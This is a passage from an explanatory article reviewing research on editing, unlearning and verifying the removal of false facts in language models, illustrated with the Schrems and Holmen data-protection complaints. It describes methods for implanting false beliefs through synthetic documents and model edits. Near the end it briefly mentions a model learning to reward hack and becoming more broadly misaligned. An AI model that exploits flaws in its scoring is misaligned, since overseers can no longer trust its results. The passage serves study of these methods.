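|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, credit for matching tokens | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Task instructions precede the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
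| The model writes its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| A second model judges the answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| The answer runs to its natural end | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

The largest drop comes from the last step. Many edited models gave the right answer and then kept going. One wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Gu and colleagues, who adopted the same kind of judging, told their judge to mark repeated answers as incorrect, but repeating a correct answer is less serious than following it with a false claim. ChatGPT would do Schrems little harm by giving his correct birthday three times in a row, but it could do Holmen a lot of harm by correctly calling him a private citizen of Trondheim and then falsely saying he had committed a crime.

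A company with many complainants would also need its edits to keep working as they accumulate. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 9 percent, although one form of fine-tuning still reached 40.5 percent. Newer editing methods work better over long series of edits.

### Correcting a model's own mistakes

Gu and colleagues tested three of these newer editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with about 1,000 questions. To find questions the model answered firmly, they asked each one, had the model write a passage supporting its answer, and then asked again with that passage in front of the question. They kept only the questions for which the answer stayed the same. Each edit replaced the model's answer with the annotated one from the test set, which is much closer to what Schrems wants than inserting CounterFact's false statements.

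An answer that is firm in this sense can still be made up. The model wrote that 14 Irene is a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years and called "Aubert's discovery" a major breakthrough.

The table gives the results, along with those of a multiple-choice test in which the model had to choose between its old answer and the new one.

| Editor | Edit success, teacher forcing | Edit success, own answer | Paraphrase success, teacher forcing | Paraphrase success, own answer | New answer chosen in multiple choice |
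|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 92.1% | 67.8% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 89.4% | 64.8% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 83.1% | 49.2% | 37.3% |

Teacher forcing can be misleading, as the first row shows. With it, the unedited model scored almost 46 percent before any corrections had been made. The model scored 18 percent when it wrote its own answers, so the edits did not start from zero on that measure either.

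AlphaEdit was clearly the best of the three, but it still failed on about a third of the reworded questions. This scoring counted a different spelling of the right name as wrong. When a second model scored answers by meaning instead, AlphaEdit's paraphrase success was 77.8 percent. Results were worse on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where AlphaEdit's paraphrase success fell from 95.1 percent with teacher forcing to 55.6 percent without it, and UltraEdit's fell from 65.1 to 20.3 percent.

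Gu and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the two answers after the edit:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{new answer}) - \log P(\text{old answer}).$$

On reworded questions, Llama 3's log probability for the new answer exceeded that for the old one by an average of 10.94 with AlphaEdit, 6.65 with RLEdit and only 0.99 with UltraEdit. Assuming natural logarithms, a difference of 0.99 makes the new answer 2.7 times as probable as the old one. This would pass a test that checks only the model's most probable answer. But chatbots usually sample their answers, so if these were the only two possible answers, about 27 percent of users would still get the old one.

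### The old answer against the new one

A model that has really taken on a correction should prefer the new answer when given a choice between the old and the new. After AlphaEdit, the model did so in 79.4 percent of cases. After RLEdit and UltraEdit, it did so in only 41.9 and 37.3 percent, even though it often wrote the new answer when the question was open-ended. Gu and colleagues call this mismatch surface compliance. In their example, an edited model correctly wrote that Superman belongs to the DC Universe, but chose its old answer, "New Gods", in the multiple-choice test.

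The unedited model chose the new answer in 34 to 51 percent of cases, depending on the order of the options and whether it could also choose "uncertain", so UltraEdit's 37.3 percent is hardly evidence of any change. Failing this test also doesn't prove that the model still holds the old belief, since listing the old answer in the question may itself make that answer more probable. But a user who asks "Was Schrems born on this date or that one?" also lists the old answer in the question.

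Gu and colleagues then put short passages in front of the question. When the passage supported the old answer, the share of new answers from the model edited with AlphaEdit fell from 79.4 to 5.9 percent, lower than the unedited model's 14.0 percent with the same kind of passage. The edited model's share rose to 93.5 percent with a passage supporting the new answer and fell to 53.6 percent with one supporting a third answer.

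These results show that an edit gives little protection when a web search finds a page with the old error. The edits weren't necessarily defective, because developers want models to use the text they receive, and the unedited model also chose the new answer 88.5 percent of the time when a passage supported it.

In the last experiment, Gu and colleagues edited in the correct answers, replaced them with false ones, and then edited the correct answers in again. AlphaEdit's share of correct choices fell from 79.4 percent after the first round to 56.8 percent after the third, although the target answers were the same. RLEdit's fell from 41.9 to 27.8 percent and UltraEdit's from 37.3 to 34.2 percent. The researchers attribute this to residue from the conflicting edits, but some of the decline may simply come from the number of edits, which had reached about 3,000 by then. In either case, a company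 that entered the wrong date for Schrems and later corrected it might get a worse result than if it had entered the right date the first time.

Most leading chatbots now reason at length before they answer, which gives an old fact another chance to reappear. Ren and colleagues edited a version of Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. After a series of AlphaEdit edits, it gave the new answer to 46 percent of the original questions and 35 percent of the reworded ones. Edited models sometimes began correctly but returned to the outdated fact while reasoning, or made up an explanation to keep the argument coherent. A retrieval method that did not change the weights scored 90 percent on both kinds of question.

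### Facts that follow from a correction

Correcting one fact can also require other answers to change. If a model learns that Rishi Sunak has replaced Boris Johnson as British prime minister, it should also change its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on questions like this, which require linking two to four facts. GPT-J could answer 40.5 percent of them before any edits. After MEMIT edits, it could state 96.2 percent of the edited facts but answered only 7.0 percent of the multi-step questions, even though each question was asked in three wordings and one right answer was enough. Having the model write out its reasoning raised the figure to 11.8 percent.

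The position of the edited fact in the chain seems to matter. In the Sunak example, the edited fact comes first and the question names its subject, the British government. If the developer had instead edited the name of Sunak's wife, the edited fact would come second and the question would not mention its subject, Sunak. AlphaEdit and similar methods attach the new information to the subject's name, so one would expect them to do badly when the question leaves that name out. *SUIT* (2025) reports that after 100 single edits, AlphaEdit scored 48.2 percent on two-step questions with the edited fact first. With the edited fact second, AlphaEdit and MEMIT both scored zero.

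The difference between the two positions is sometimes smaller. In 2023, ROME scored about 38 percent in both positions on GPT-2. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores the positions separately, and also checks whether the model can still answer each step on its own. A single score for all multi-step questions could hide a complete failure in one position.

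The GPT-2 result comes from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), which tested a wider range of consequences. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also list Prince among the brother's siblings, and it should name the new brother when asked about the siblings of "Prince Roger Nelson". Its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same. ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38 and 66 percent across such tests, depending on the model. Putting "Imagine that" and the new fact before the question worked better than any of them.

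In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5 percent of cases, gave another wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5 percent, and wrote something like "unknown" in the rest. A regulator who searched the answers only for the old claim would miss the new errors.

Editors have improved since then, but logical consequences remain difficult. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls them the hardest category. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEdit had 99.2 percent edit success on Llama 3 but scored 60.5 percent on logical consequences. The paper's own method scored 72.1 percent. These scores are generous because Huang and colleagues gave every editor a set of related facts to edit along with the main one. In the *SUIT* test, which used single edits,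 AlphaEdit scored 21 percent on logical consequences.

Ren and colleagues found an even larger gap when the model wrote its own answers after a long series of edits. On Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit had 69.5 percent edit success and 55.5 percent paraphrase success, but scored only 8.6 percent on a mixed set of questions that used other names for the subject, tested causal consequences or reversed the original question.

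### Asking the question backwards

A reversed question states the old answer and asks for the subject. Such questions hardly matter for a birthday, since few people ask a chatbot who was born on a particular day. They matter more for a murder, because someone may ask about the crime without having heard of Holmen.

As with the Space Needle, an edit can leave the answer to the reversed question unchanged, according to the review of earlier work in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The model may store the two directions separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models trained in ways that let them answer in both directions and found that their internal representations of a fact and its reverse were still far apart.

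Whether an edit carries over could depend on how the model learned its facts. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial networks of relations. Some developed an internal structure that let an edit carry over to the reversed fact and to other facts that followed from it. Models without that structure became inconsistent after the edit. No current editing method can add this structure to a chatbot that is already trained, so the result is more useful for designing new models than for correcting existing ones.

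A reversed question can also make a correction look better than it is. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 unedited models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but did equally well on both when the questions were multiple choice. When they reasoned before answering, models recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not state directly. So if a model fails to name Holmen when OpenAI asks who killed two boys in Trondheim, it may still store the link but be unable to recall it. To check, OpenAI would have to repeat the question with a list of names, and again with reasoning switched on.

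### Other languages

Holmen would want a correction to hold in Norwegian, and Schrems in German. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) prepared 1,010 edits in matching Chinese and English versions and used MEMIT to make 1,000 of them in Llama 3. The edits scored lower when the questions were in the other language. Edits in Chinese scored 63.2 percent on Chinese questions and 19.6 percent on English ones, while edits in English scored 75.5 percent on English questions and 44.4 percent on Chinese ones.

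The study gives no scores for the unedited model, so MEMIT's scores alone can't show whether its English edits partly carried over into Chinese. Another editor, PMET, scored about 20 percent in English and about 42 or 43 percent in Chinese, whichever language the edits were in. The unedited model therefore probably scores about the same, perhaps because the test gives credit for matching tokens. If so, MEMIT's edits hardly carried over in either direction.

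The changes to the weights fit this reading. The Chinese and English changes had a cosine of 0.03 to 0.04, so they were nearly at right angles. When Hu and colleagues made the edits in both languages together, MEMIT scored 63.2 percent in Chinese and 72.7 percent in English, close to the best result for each language alone. A developer could therefore make one edit per language, though this would require many more edits.

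Chinese and English are an unusually distant pair. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its own editor in one language can carry over to others, and gives an example in English and Spanish. European languages mostly spell "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" the same way, which might help an edit attached to his name carry over. Nobody seems to have checked this for Norwegian. The 12-language test set in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) includes German but no Scandinavian language.

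### What would have to change for Holmen

Suppose a model falsely believes that Arve Hjalmar Holmen murdered two of his sons, and OpenAI edits the model to correct that belief. The table lists some other questions whose answers would also have to change.

| Question | Answer after a full correction | Coverage in existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| What did Arve Hjalmar Holmen do to his sons? | Nothing criminal | Reworded questions |
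| Has Arve Holmen been to prison? | No | Other names for the subject, logical consequences |
| How many of his sons are alive? | Three | Logical consequences |
| Is the youngest boy's father in prison? | No | Two-step questions with the edited fact second |
| Who killed two boys in Trondheim in December 2020? | No such crime is known | Reversed questions, but not about invented events |
| Hva er Arve Hjalmar Holmen dømt for? (What has he been convicted of?) | Nothing | Other languages, but not Norwegian |
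| Should a football club let him coach children? | The murder story is no reason to refuse | None of the tests above |

For Schrems, the list would be much shorter. A new birth date changes his age, his star sign and whether he is older than someone else, which all follow from the date by simple rules.

Holmen's case is harder to test because the crime never took place. Researchers usually use a database to look up what follows from an edit's new answer. If WALL-E's creator becomes James Watt, for example, the creator's employer becomes the University of Glasgow. If Holmen's crime becomes "none", there is no new crime to look up, and the victims, the trial and the sentence all have to disappear.

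The murder story is also an event with several people, a place and a date. Ren and colleagues tested editing methods on events as well as single facts. Most methods that change the weights performed poorly even with one edited event, and AlphaEdit did considerably worse on events than on single facts.

The last question in the table requires a judgment. A model could correctly answer that Holmen has no criminal record and still advise the club against him. The tests of belief depth in the next section are needed to find out whether the old claim influences such advice.

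### Famous subjects and short answers

These tests may not apply to false beliefs about private people. *MQuAKE* uses only the most common fifth of the entities in its database. QAEdit comes largely from trivia questions, which are unlikely to be about someone like Holmen. Most answers in editing tests are also shorter than five tokens, whereas ChatGPT's answer about Holmen was a short biography.

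A correction may carry over to related questions more easily when its subject is obscure. Cohen and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J with ROME and found that the model got 53.8 percent of logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5 percent for subjects of popular Wikipedia pages. They suggest that edits to famous subjects affect many more related facts. A model that has learned little about Holmen has fewer facts that could contradict the correction.

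But the comparison leaves out much of what would matter to Holmen. Cohen and colleagues scored only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. For GPT-J, that was 76 percent of the questions about popular subjects and 34 percent of those about random ones, so the least-known facts were the most likely to be left out. Even the random subjects had an entry in a public database, which Holmen presumably did not have in August 2024.

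Removal is also harder to confirm when the claim is obscure. Calderon and colleagues found that the best models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but that their recall of the rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. A model could fail to repeat a claim about a private person through a series of direct questions, then repeat it when a user supplies the right context. This applies only to claims in the training text, not to ones the model makes up.

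Most of these experiments also used models with about 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than those behind today's leading chatbots. Corrections could hold better in larger models, since Cohen and colleagues found that ROME handled the consequences of an edit better as model size increased, up to the 20 billion weights of their largest model. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on ChatGPT because they cannot edit its weights.

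The tests use short answers, so they probably overstate how well a correction would hold for Holmen. A model can give a birthday in a few tokens, but it has many more chances to add something false when it writes a biography. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, edited models often gave the right answer first and then went wrong. A test for Holmen would have to ask "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" and check everything the model writes until it stops.

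## Whether the old belief is gone or only hidden

A corrected model could answer every reworded, translated and reversed question correctly and still hold the old claim in its weights. The correction counts as removal only if the old claim is no easier to recover from this model than from one that never held it. This comparison is necessary because a persistent user can get almost any model to state almost any claim. If someone keeps insisting that Schrems was born on a particular wrong date, a model that never learned that date may repeat it.

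Researchers look for traces of the old belief by challenging the model in conversation, reading its internal activity with linear probes, and training it a little further to measure how fast the belief comes back.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Anyone who can use a chatbot can challenge its answers, so noyb could run this kind of test itself. The tester might tell the model that its recent training contained an error, argue against the corrected answer, or ask the model to find the mistake in a text that states the corrected answer. If the model returns to the old claim without the tester having mentioned it, the claim was probably still in the weights. If the model keeps the new answer, the tester knows only that these challenges failed, and a different one might still bring back the old claim.

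A linear probe needs access to the inside of the model. It takes the vector $h$ that the model computes for a statement at one layer and calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on examples with known labels, such as true and false statements about geography. The probe can then estimate whether the model treats a new statement, perhaps one about Schrems's birthday, as true.

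But a probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use for its answers. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, studied a small model that recites software licenses from memory. They trained a probe to tell memorized texts from similar ones the model had not memorized, then removed the probe's direction $w$ from the model's activity at one layer. The probe's advantage over a control test at that layer fell from 64 to 16 percentage points, but the model kept reciting the memorized texts. On average, each token of those texts remained at least 89 percent as probable as before.

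A failed probe is also weak evidence that the belief is gone, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Accuracy far below chance can be mistaken for complete erasure. After one of Rupa and Andy's own attempts at erasure, a probe classified only 18.9 percent of the texts correctly at the deepest layer, where guessing would give 50 percent, but reversing the probe's answers makes 81.1 percent correct. Rupa and Andy therefore report whichever is larger, accuracy or one minus accuracy.

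In a relearning test, the researcher trains the corrected model on the old claim, or on related ones, and counts the training steps until the model states the old claim again. If the corrected model needs ten steps and a model that never learned the claim needs a thousand, some trace of the claim survived the correction. The count means little without the comparison model, since training on a claim teaches it to any model. No such comparison model exists for a commercial chatbot, and making one would mean retraining from scratch.

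When a developer has edited or removed many facts at once, researchers can partly avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of them and testing it on the rest, as Guo and colleagues did with athletes. This doesn't work for a single birthday, because retraining on it would leave no other facts to test, so OpenAI would have to test Schrems's date along with other people's.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

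Slocum and colleagues used challenges and probes extensively to test the beliefs they had implanted with synthetic documents. They measured what they call "belief depth", which is whether a model uses a claim in related tasks, maintains it under pressure, and represents it internally like genuine knowledge. They chose 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What the claim contradicts |
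|---|---|---|
| After the training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the training text ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

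The researchers used three methods to implant each claim in Llama 3.3 70B: a system prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. For the system prompt, they had another model write 20 versions, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one.

In the first tests, the model was given tasks where the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned. For the claim that bakers use 450°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs, which depend on oven temperature. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth. After prompting or training on synthetic documents, responses generally fitted the false claim, though less often for egregious claims in the practical tasks. After AlphaEdit, the model often failed to use the claim. Training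 on synthetic documents about gravity even changed the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The documents were all in English, but the claims came up just as reliably when the researchers asked about them in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. MEMIT's edits, by comparison, hardly seemed to carry over between English and Chinese.

Prompting did much worse under challenge. The researchers told the models to scrutinize their answers, saying "You were just finetuned on something false". One implanted claim was that Kansas voters in 2022 had passed, by 52 to 48 percent, an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution. In fact, 59 percent of voters rejected it. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the true result. If the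 AlphaEdit edit had been used to correct a false belief, that belief would have returned as soon as someone expressed doubt.

In a four-turn debate, a second model pointed out contradictions and argued that the claim was false. The model trained on documents usually kept to its claim and defended it with invented details from the documents, such as a high turnout in rural Kansas, while prompted models often gave way. Belief in the egregious claims was brittle even after training on documents. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

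Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim in at most 10 percent of the reasoning texts. When it did switch, it usually moved toward the truth on egregious claims and toward the falsehood on plausible ones. The researchers suggest that models may not have learned to question their own beliefs, so a future model could do better.

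A model can hold a new belief deeply without losing the old one. In one of these texts, Qwen wrote that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes, though no one had mentioned that temperature, then decided on the implanted 450°F anyway. Slocum and colleagues say they measured how deep the new belief went and did not focus on whether an adversary could extract the old one.

### What the probes found

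Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of truth probe. They trained the standard kind on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. Whether the claims were implanted by prompting or by training on synthetic documents, the probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the prompted models also passed the probe, even though they often abandoned their claims when challenged. A company could therefore get a model to pass a standard truth probe with a well-written system prompt, without changing the weights.

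For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had left alone. They trained a linear probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true from false, then tested it on the remaining one. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods. When the researchers had used synthetic documents to implant the claims, though, it did not distinguish some of them from genuine knowledge. It missed all the claims about events after the end of the training text and three of the five about events shortly before it.

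The probe may flag a claim that the model doesn't treat as false. The probe seems to have relied partly on how ordinary a statement was, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than web pages do.

In another experiment, a notice at the top of every document warned that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened only the model's belief in egregious claims, and even adding an explanation of exactly which parts were false had little or no effect on the others. In a further experiment, the training conversations told the model to pretend that the claim was true, and the model no longer held the claim once the researchers removed the instruction. If a developer teaches a correction as a kind of role-play, it could fail in the same way.

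The experiment with the notices is a bad sign for Holmen, because news articles about his complaint repeat the murder story in order to deny it. But the comparison is loose, since the synthetic documents gave a short warning and then asserted their claims at length, while the denial is the main point of the news articles.

The method may work well on larger models, since the implanted claims took hold equally well or better as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. It may work less well for beliefs meant to change how a model behaves. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted the same tests to an implanted belief about reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The synthetic documents did not prevent the model from becoming more generally misaligned when it later learned to reward hack.

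### Restoring a truth

Slocum and colleagues tried to make models believe falsehoods, but a complainant wants a false belief corrected, which should be easier. A true claim fits with other true claims, so a model that reasons about its consequences should run into fewer contradictions. Web searches are also more likely to support it. Slocum and colleagues found that the documents worked better when the unedited model assigned the claim a higher probability, and this measure explained close to 60 percent of the variation on most tests. In the Kansas example, pressure moved the weaker edits toward the truth.

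The Kansas result was well documented, though, and the model's training text presumably contained many accurate reports of it. That support is missing when the training text is mostly wrong about someone. If a hundred web pages give Schrems the wrong birthday and two give the right one, the right date is the surprising claim. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues more generally that, to a model, a new fact that contradicts its prior knowledge looks the same as a falsehood. The paper's experiments do not test this, since they train models on false outcomes of news events and do not compare them with true corrections.

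A birthday should be easier to correct because general knowledge doesn't contradict any particular date. The correction should resemble implanting a plausible event more than implanting a new law of gravity. It is less clear which of these Holmen's correction resembles, because the truth is that nothing happened.

Few studies test real corrections. Gu and colleagues did so with a multiple-choice test, and after edits with two of their three editing methods, the model still chose its old error more often than the right answer.

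Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, come closer to a complete test. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and later retrained them on the truth. To find out whether a claim affected decisions as well as answers, they invented a game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital is in a given group of four cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, so the choice can change only if the answers do.

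Each city has its own pattern of answers to seven questions, and any two patterns differ on four of them. If the model gets one answer wrong, the true capital is still the closest match. For the false capital to be the closest match, the model must normally give the false capital's answer to at least three of the four questions that distinguish the two cities.

After training on 1,000 false statements about each country, eight models preferred the false capital on 95.8 to 100 percent of direct questions. In the game, the false capital won on only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of boards. That was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than after the same amount of truthful training. Some of the gap between direct questions and the game comes from the game's built-in tolerance for errors. But even on a single distinguishing question, the smallest model favored the false capital's side on only 42.4 percent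 of boards, compared with about 28 percent after truthful training.

The reverse case is more troubling for a complainant. After training on half as many false statements, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so those facts would have passed a direct test. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model's choice changed from the true capital to the false one. For these facts, the true capital had been roughly 100 million times as probable per token as the false one before the false training, and was only 1.16 times as probable afterward.

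When Tian and Rizoiu then trained the models on the true capitals, the models gave the right answers again, but their decisions based on those answers did not recover. This is the closest to a direct test of correcting an implanted falsehood. It doesn't prove that traces of the falsehood caused the bad decisions, because further training can itself do damage. In some of their other runs, models trained only on true statements answered every direct question correctly but still got most decisions wrong.

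The same study includes a case closer to the murder story. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Models trained on the posts wrote about arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, often without the false number. Models trained on corrected versions mentioned such arrests in 3 of 36. A regulator who searched ChatGPT's answers for "21 years" or for a pond could similarly miss a vaguer statement that Holmen had harmed his children.

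### What returns after unlearning

Relearning tests are the natural check on unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took facts that a model was supposed to have unlearned, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the others, which nobody could have guessed from the first group. The retraining restored 88 percent of the model's original accuracy, so a model that scored 80 percent before unlearning would return to about 70. Since the retraining text did not contain the tested facts, they must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

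Deeb and Roger also warn that unlearning looks more robust when researchers first add the facts by fine-tuning, as with TOFU's invented authors, than when the model learned them in pretraining. In a related result, Rupa and Andy's probe for texts memorized in pretraining scored no better than chance on a secret they had added to the same model by fine-tuning. Good results on TOFU may therefore be weak evidence that a method can remove a birthday that a chatbot learned from the web.

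Recovery doesn't always require training. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and another unlearning method on questions about hazardous knowledge. Simply rewording a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise a model's accuracy more than tenfold.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, offer an explanation. For every neuron (here, a single number in the model's internal vectors), they multiplied its activity $h$ by its effect on the probability $P$ of the old answer:

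$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P}{\partial h}.$$

The neuron makes the old answer more probable if $A$ is positive and less probable if $A$ is negative. Real erasure should shrink the positive contributions. With most of the methods tested, the negative contributions grew by more than the positive ones shrank.

Suppose some neurons contribute +5 to a wrong birthday, and unlearning adds others that contribute −6. The total is now −1, and the model stops giving the date. If later training weakens the second group to −2, the total rises to +3 and the date returns, although nobody has taught it to the model again.

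Yang and colleagues unlearned facts about celebrities from Llama and Qwen until the models answered none of the test questions correctly, then retrained them on 10 or 30 percent of those facts and tested them on the rest. Before unlearning, Llama had answered 91.9 percent of the questions correctly and Qwen 78.8 percent. The researchers also developed SSIUU, a method that penalizes any growth in the negative contributions. The table shows how many of the remaining facts came back.

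| Unlearning method | Llama 3.2, 10% retrained | Llama 3.2, 30% retrained | Qwen 2.5, 10% retrained | Qwen 2.5, 30% retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 23.3% | 47.9% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 29.4% |

The smaller figures are hard to interpret. The researchers treated 33 percent as a stopping point for unlearning, apparently because random guessing would score that much. Recovery to 15 or 20 percent is therefore no evidence that a fact remained, though recovery to 68 or 75 percent clearly is. A score of zero right after unlearning is also suspicious, because a model that had never held the facts would sometimes answer correctly by chance. A model that never does may be avoiding the correct answer.

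In 2026, Rupa and Andy reported an even faster return. They trained a tiny model of about 810,000 weights to complete a sentence containing a secret, then edited the secret out in several ways. The secret came back within one to three steps when they trained the edited models on it again. Even after the edits and before this retraining, a probe could perfectly separate the secret from a control text.

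On its own, this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers don't report how many steps a model that never held the secret needs, and a model this small might learn one sentence very quickly anyway. The unedited model needed two steps on the same measure, so the counts are too low to show much difference between models. Rupa and Andy also acknowledge that the perfect probe score was nearly guaranteed in models that held only one secret.

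Their test with nine secrets is more convincing, because the probe had to classify a secret that was not in its training data. MEMIT cut the lowest probability of a secret from 98 percent to less than 0.01 percent, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 100 percent. They also trained the old model to imitate a clean one that had never memorized the secrets. The two then behaved almost identically, but the probe scored 92 percent on the imitator and at most 66 percent on the clean model. The imitator therefore failed a test that does match the definition of removal.

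### A fresh set of weights

The failure may be due to the old weights rather than to imitation itself. Training one model, the student, to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and the student can start from random weights instead of the old ones. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared these two starting points in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs, including those on Korean text, until the two agreed almost perfectly. They gave a student with random weights the same training.

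All three models behaved alike at this point, but when the researchers trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the clean model. The student that had started from random weights learned it at close to the clean model's speed, because it had copied only the clean model's outputs, which contained no usable Korean. The researchers saw the same pattern with arithmetic, where they wanted the model to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

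Developers of real chatbots have no clean model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted ability with ordinary unlearning methods, then distilled the suppressed model into a fresh one. The fresh models relearned the ability far more slowly than the suppressed ones, and in some cases about as slowly as a model retrained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the unlearning had worked. RMU did worst in arithmetic, leaving the model with 6.8 percent accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62 percent on addition and subtraction.

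Starting from random weights is expensive. A cheaper version damages the old weights without discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (keep the old weights) to 1 (discard them). The developer then repairs the damaged model by distillation. At its strongest setting, this was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01 percent of the training text, which matters when nobody can find every page that mentions a person.

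No company would pay to distill a model just to correct one birth date. But developers already distill large models into smaller ones to cut running costs, so OpenAI could first suppress a batch of disputed claims and then distill as usual. The smaller model would still learn any errors left in the larger model's outputs. If the larger model gave the wrong date for Schrems in one answer out of 20, a smaller model that closely matched it would do the same. Lee and colleagues removed whole abilities, so their results might not apply to a single fact about one person.

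### Whether hidden remains matter

Holmen suffered from what ChatGPT wrote, so if no user ever reads the murder story again, he arguably has little reason to care about a trace that only a researcher can find. The relearning tests here all require someone to train the model, and a person willing to do that could teach it to accuse Holmen even if no trace of the story remained. On this view, a regulator should test what users can read rather than what remains in the weights. The German court orders and the CNIL's acceptance of filters are consistent with this view.

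A hidden claim can do harm without appearing in any answer. In Tian and Rizoiu's game, facts that seemed to be gone when tested directly still changed the model's decisions. A company that used a model to rank job applicants might never ask it whether Holmen had been to prison, and Holmen would never learn why he ranked low. The experiment used facts about capital cities and mostly small models, so it shows only that such an effect is possible. A hidden claim can also resurface after ordinary later training. And if the weights do contain personal data, Sardeli's legal objection to merely hiding a false claim applies whether or not anyone reads it.

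How much this matters depends on the claim. A hidden wrong birthday could hardly hurt Schrems so long as the model gives the right one and uses it to work out his age. If the model had learned from its training text that someone was accused of murder, checking more than its answers would be justified, because that accusation could hurt the person badly even if it were hidden.

If ChatGPT made the story up, a relearning test would show nothing unusual even before any correction, and the next user could still get an answer claiming that Holmen had killed his sons.

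## Whether a correction survives later changes to the model

Developers usually keep training a model after correcting it, and companies that build products on it train it for their own tasks. Most of these companies also compress it to make it cheaper to run, and the developer eventually replaces it. A correction that passed every test could fail after any of these steps, even if the step was unrelated to Schrems or Holmen.

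### Fine-tuning after an edit

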